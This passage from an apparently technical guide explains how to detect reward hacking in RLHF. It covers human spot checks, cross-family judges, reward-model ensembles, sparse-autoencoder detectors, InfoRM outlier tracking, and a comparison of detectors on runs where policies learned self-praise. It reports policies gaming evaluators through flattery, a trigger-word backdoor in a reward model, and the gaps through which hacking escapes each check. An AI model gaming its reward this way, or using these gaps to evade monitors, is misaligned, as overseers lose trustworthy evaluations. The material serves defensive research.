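Here p is a rough guess at the share of answers that fail. If p is about 20%, a sample of 62 answers gives a margin of error of 10 percentage points, and a sample of 246 gives a margin of 5.

Comparing two groups is more informative than measuring a single rate. Suppose the policy has written eight answers to each of 500 prompts. The tester draws 62 answers from those that scored highest for their prompt and 62 from the rest, mixes them, and gives them to readers who don't see the scores. If the evaluator is sound, the top group should contain fewer bad answers. If readers reject 24 in the top group and 12 in the other, the evaluator seems to be selecting for a fault. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time.

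People can check whether training has helped by comparing the trained and untrained policies' answers side by side. If the trained policy's true win rate is 40%, they need about 194 comparisons for an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below half. At five minutes each, this is about 16 hours of reading. Fifty comparisons are enough only if the true win rate is about 30% or lower.

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find rare exploits. If a flaw affects 1% of answers, reviewers need to read 299 randomly chosen answers to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the flaw raises the score, it will be more common among the highest-scoring answers, so sampling from those helps.

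This check can fail because flattery and confident errors can please the readers as much as they please the evaluator. In the experiment described in *The Policy Cliff*, human ratings rose while correctness fell. Readers should therefore have the sources or a reference answer, and on specialised subjects they should be experts. Asking them whether each claim is true also works better than asking for an overall impression, which a pleasant tone influences most.

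### A second evaluator from another model family

A second evaluator can score every answer and costs far less than human readers, since it usually needs only one extra pass through a model. It should come from a different model family and preferably be trained on different preference data.

The two evaluators' scores need a common scale. For each evaluator, the tester can subtract the average score of the untrained policy's answers and divide by the standard deviation of those scores. Suppose that after training, the average on this scale is 2.5 for the training evaluator and 0.3 for the second one. The improvement is large on the first evaluator's scores but very small on the second's, so readers should start with the answers on which the two differ most.

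Strong judges from other model families detected the failing policies in several rubric experiments, including those of Mahmoud and colleagues, but the results of Wang and colleagues include a possible miss. The table shows three versions of their instruction-following policy. IFBench tests whether answers follow instructions that a program can verify, while Arena-Hard uses a language model to compare pairs of answers.

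| Policy | IFBench | Arena-Hard | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| Trained with the clean judge | 33.3 | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Trained with the judge that rewards self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 | 3.9 |

The policy that had learned to praise itself lost eight points on IFBench but nothing on Arena-Hard, where it scored above the policy trained with the clean judge. Anyone choosing between the two on Arena-Hard alone would have picked the self-praising policy. Wang and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's judge favours the policy's new habits. Another possibility is that the policy mostly got worse at following instructions, which Arena-Hard measures less directly. Gaps of a point or two may also be noise.

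The main weakness of a second evaluator is that it may favour the same answers as the first, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text and from similar human preferences. In Gehrmann's experiment on summaries, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other more often than human raters did. Zhang and colleagues ran separate searches against their two reward models, so their results don't show whether one model would have given a low score to the nonsense that the other scored highly.

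### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained for the same job, often on the same data with different random seeds. When their scores for an answer disagree, at least one score must be wrong, and the answer is probably unlike those in their training data.

In 2023, Coste and colleagues combined the members' scores into one reward by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for the variance. The table applies these rules to invented scores from three reward models.

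| Answer | Scores | Average | Lowest | Average − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and correct | 2.0, 2.2, 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.19 |
| Strange, but two models like it | 0.5, 3.0, 4.3 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 1.36 |
| Flattering and wrong | 3.8, 4.0, 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.99 |

The average ranks the strange answer above the correct one, while both cautious rules reject it. But all three rules rank the flattering answer first, because the members agree about it. If the people who labelled the training data liked flattery, every model trained on those labels will tend to reward it. Training with a new random seed doesn't remove this shared bias, because it only changes a model's accidental errors.

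Another 2023 paper, by Eisenstein and colleagues, is subtitled "Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but do not Eliminate Reward Hacking". It documented preferences for long answers, numbered lists and a positive tone, and the benchmark in *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* takes its three kinds of bias from it. Ensemble members built on different base models and trained on different labels should share fewer errors, but they cost more to make.

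In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) used the ensembles as baselines for their own reward model, InfoRM, and asked GPT-4 to compare the resulting policies. With Qwen2.5-7B on prompts about helpfulness, the InfoRM policy won 71.1% of comparisons and lost 13.4% against the policy trained with a single standard reward model. Against the policy trained with the averaged ensemble, it won 34.8% and lost 22.0%, so the ensemble closed most of the gap. With Llama 3 8B, the ensemble made little difference. The InfoRM policy won 40.5% and lost 20.1% against the single-model policy, and won 37.3% and lost 21.3% against the averaged-ensemble policy.

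Those results concern ensembles used as a reward. Disagreement between an ensemble's members can also be a warning sign of over-optimisation, and in Akter and colleagues' comparison it was a better one than answer length or formatting features. The computation grows with the number of members, since each has to score every answer. The tester must also put the members' scores on a common scale, or their arbitrary offsets will look like disagreement.

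### A detector that reads the evaluator's features

The remaining signals come from inside the evaluator, so the tester needs access to its internal numbers. The tester therefore can't use these signals with an AI judge available only through a company's interface.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network applied to a reward model's middle layers. At each token, these layers hold a long list of numbers in which many concepts overlap. The autoencoder translates this list into a much longer one, with 16,384 entries, and is trained to keep most of them at zero. Each entry, or feature, then tends to represent a single concept, such as a warning.

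To check a pair of responses, the researchers averaged each response's features over its tokens and took the absolute difference between the two lists. A small classifier then predicted whether someone had altered the pair in a way that reversed the preference. For the larger Skywork model on harmlessness pairs, it was 94.6% accurate on paraphrases and 93.9% accurate on added praise and warnings. An identical classifier given the original numbers instead of the features reached 50.9% and 68.9%.

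The researchers also tried the detector on unfamiliar edits:

| Edit | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases by GPT-4o, as in training | 94.6% | 98.8 |
| Paraphrases by Claude | 72.5% | 89.6 |
| Praise and warnings with the training phrases | 93.9% | 98.4 |
| Praise and warnings with new phrases | 83.1% | 97.5 |

AUC is the percentage chance that the detector rates a random altered pair as more suspicious than a random unaltered one. AUC fell less than accuracy, so part of the problem is that the cut-off for flagging a pair no longer suited the new edits. A few labelled examples of those edits could correct the cut-off.

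A more serious doubt is that the detector could merely be recognising rewritten text. The researchers trained it to separate altered pairs whose preference had flipped from unaltered pairs, so it could do well without learning anything about why preferences flip. The drop on Claude's paraphrases fits that explanation. Altered pairs whose preference did not flip would be a useful control.

False alarms would also be a problem in practice. If 1 pair in 100 were affected, and the detector were wrong on 5.4% of both affected and unaffected pairs, it would raise about 9 correct alarms and 53 false ones per 1,000 pairs. The researchers have not tried the detector on a policy during training, but suggest doing so as a next step.

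The method seems better suited to rare triggers than to diffuse changes in wording. In the poisoned model, the trigger word activated a small group of features, and suppressing that group restored 95.1% of the harmlessness preferences that the trigger had reversed. For paraphrases, the same procedure restored 35.4%, about the same as suppressing random features (34.8%). However, the researchers knew the trigger and had examples of its effect to train on, which they would not have for an unknown trigger.

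### Outliers in a compressed representation

InfoRM is a reward model that can flag over-optimisation without needing examples of hacked answers. It compresses each response into a short list of numbers and calculates the score from that list. Training rewards the model for predicting people's preferences and penalises it for keeping other information about the text. Miao and colleagues expect this to make it discard irrelevant features.

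The check compares the trained policy's answers with those of the starting policy in this compressed form:

D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

Here s is the list for one answer, μ is the average list for the starting policy's answers, and Σ describes how those lists vary. A step away from the average adds more to D, the Mahalanobis distance, in directions where the starting policy's answers vary little. For example, if the list holds two independent numbers with averages of 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 0.2, an answer at (2, 0) has a D² of 4. An answer at (1, 1) is closer to the average in ordinary distance, but its D² is 1 + 25 = 26.

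In this example, about 1% of the starting policy's answers should have a D² above 9.21 if its lists follow a normal distribution. The tester flags answers above that limit and tracks the share flagged, which Miao and colleagues call the Mahalanobis outlier probability. A steep rise above 1% is a warning of over-optimisation.

In experiments with four language models, the share of outliers in InfoRM's representation stayed low early in training, then rose sharply for policies trained with a standard reward model. Most of the answers that GPT-4 labelled as hacked were among these outliers. In a standard reward model's representation, outliers were more scattered and did not reliably mark hacked answers. A developer who wants this signal therefore has to train an InfoRM model, but that model can monitor a policy that is learning from another evaluator.

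GPT-4 made its labels from a list of known problems (excessive caution, irrelevance, and wordy or repetitive text), so the results provide little evidence about flattery or subtle errors. Distance from the starting policy is also an imperfect sign of over-optimisation. A policy that learns to solve harder problems will move away too, and one that exploits a habit the starting policy already had may hardly move.

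Miao and colleagues also subtract D from the reward during training. GPT-4 judged the resulting policies to be better, but the outlier share is no longer independent evidence when D is subtracted during training.

### Detectors compared on the same training runs

Wang and colleagues ran eight detectors on the six runs in which their policy exploited the planted bias. The detectors received the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the bonus. Each detector had to identify the step at which hacking began.

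| Detector | Runs detected | Average error in those runs (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 20 |
| Specialised agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 6 of 6 | 28 |
| Claude Code with a Qwen model | 6 of 6 | 33 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet | 6 of 6 | 45 |
| Claude Code with Opus | 6 of 6 | 46 |
| Claude Code with Haiku | 6 of 6 | 70 |
| Monitor that reads the policy's reasoning | 3 of 6 | 72 |
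| The same monitor, with scores | 3 of 6 | 100 |

The two monitors examined each step in isolation, where a single answer with a kind closing phrase looks harmless. The specialised agent compared early answers with late ones, proposed a shortcut, counted how often it occurred and searched for the step at which it became common. It raised an alarm only if these checks supported a proposed shortcut. This is a practical way to look for rare patterns because nobody has to name them in advance.

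The errors don't show how soon an alarm would come in a live run, since the agents could use later answers to date an early change. The comparison also leaves out the two runs without hacking, so it doesn't measure false alarms. Each run had one planted bias that left a countable trace in the text. A policy that slowly became more flattering would be harder to catch. Wang and colleagues did not test ensembles, sparse autoencoders or InfoRM.

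*RH-Detect* (2026) compares language models as detectors on a wider range of material from eleven public datasets. On open-ended tasks, the models' AUC ranged from 81.7 to 96.2. The four strongest models were less accurate on two datasets in which a policy uses tools over many turns. Training a detector on examples gave uneven gains that did not carry over to other types of task, so a tester should measure a detector's accuracy on the kind of output it will monitor.

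### Matching the check to the failure

| Failure | Most useful checks | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery, confident error or an empty safe answer | Verified answers or expert readers, then a second evaluator from another family | Flaws that also please the readers and the second evaluator |
| Errors subtler than the planted ones | Labels on the highest-scoring answers, compared with lower-scoring ones | Errors that take readers longer to find than they have |
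| Text that no tester would write | A KL penalty, the answers' probability under the starting policy, ensemble disagreement, outliers in InfoRM | Fluent text close to the starting policy's style |
| A flaw behind a rare pattern | A search of the training log for patterns that become more common, and a sparse autoencoder if the trigger is known | A pattern that the policy has not yet found |
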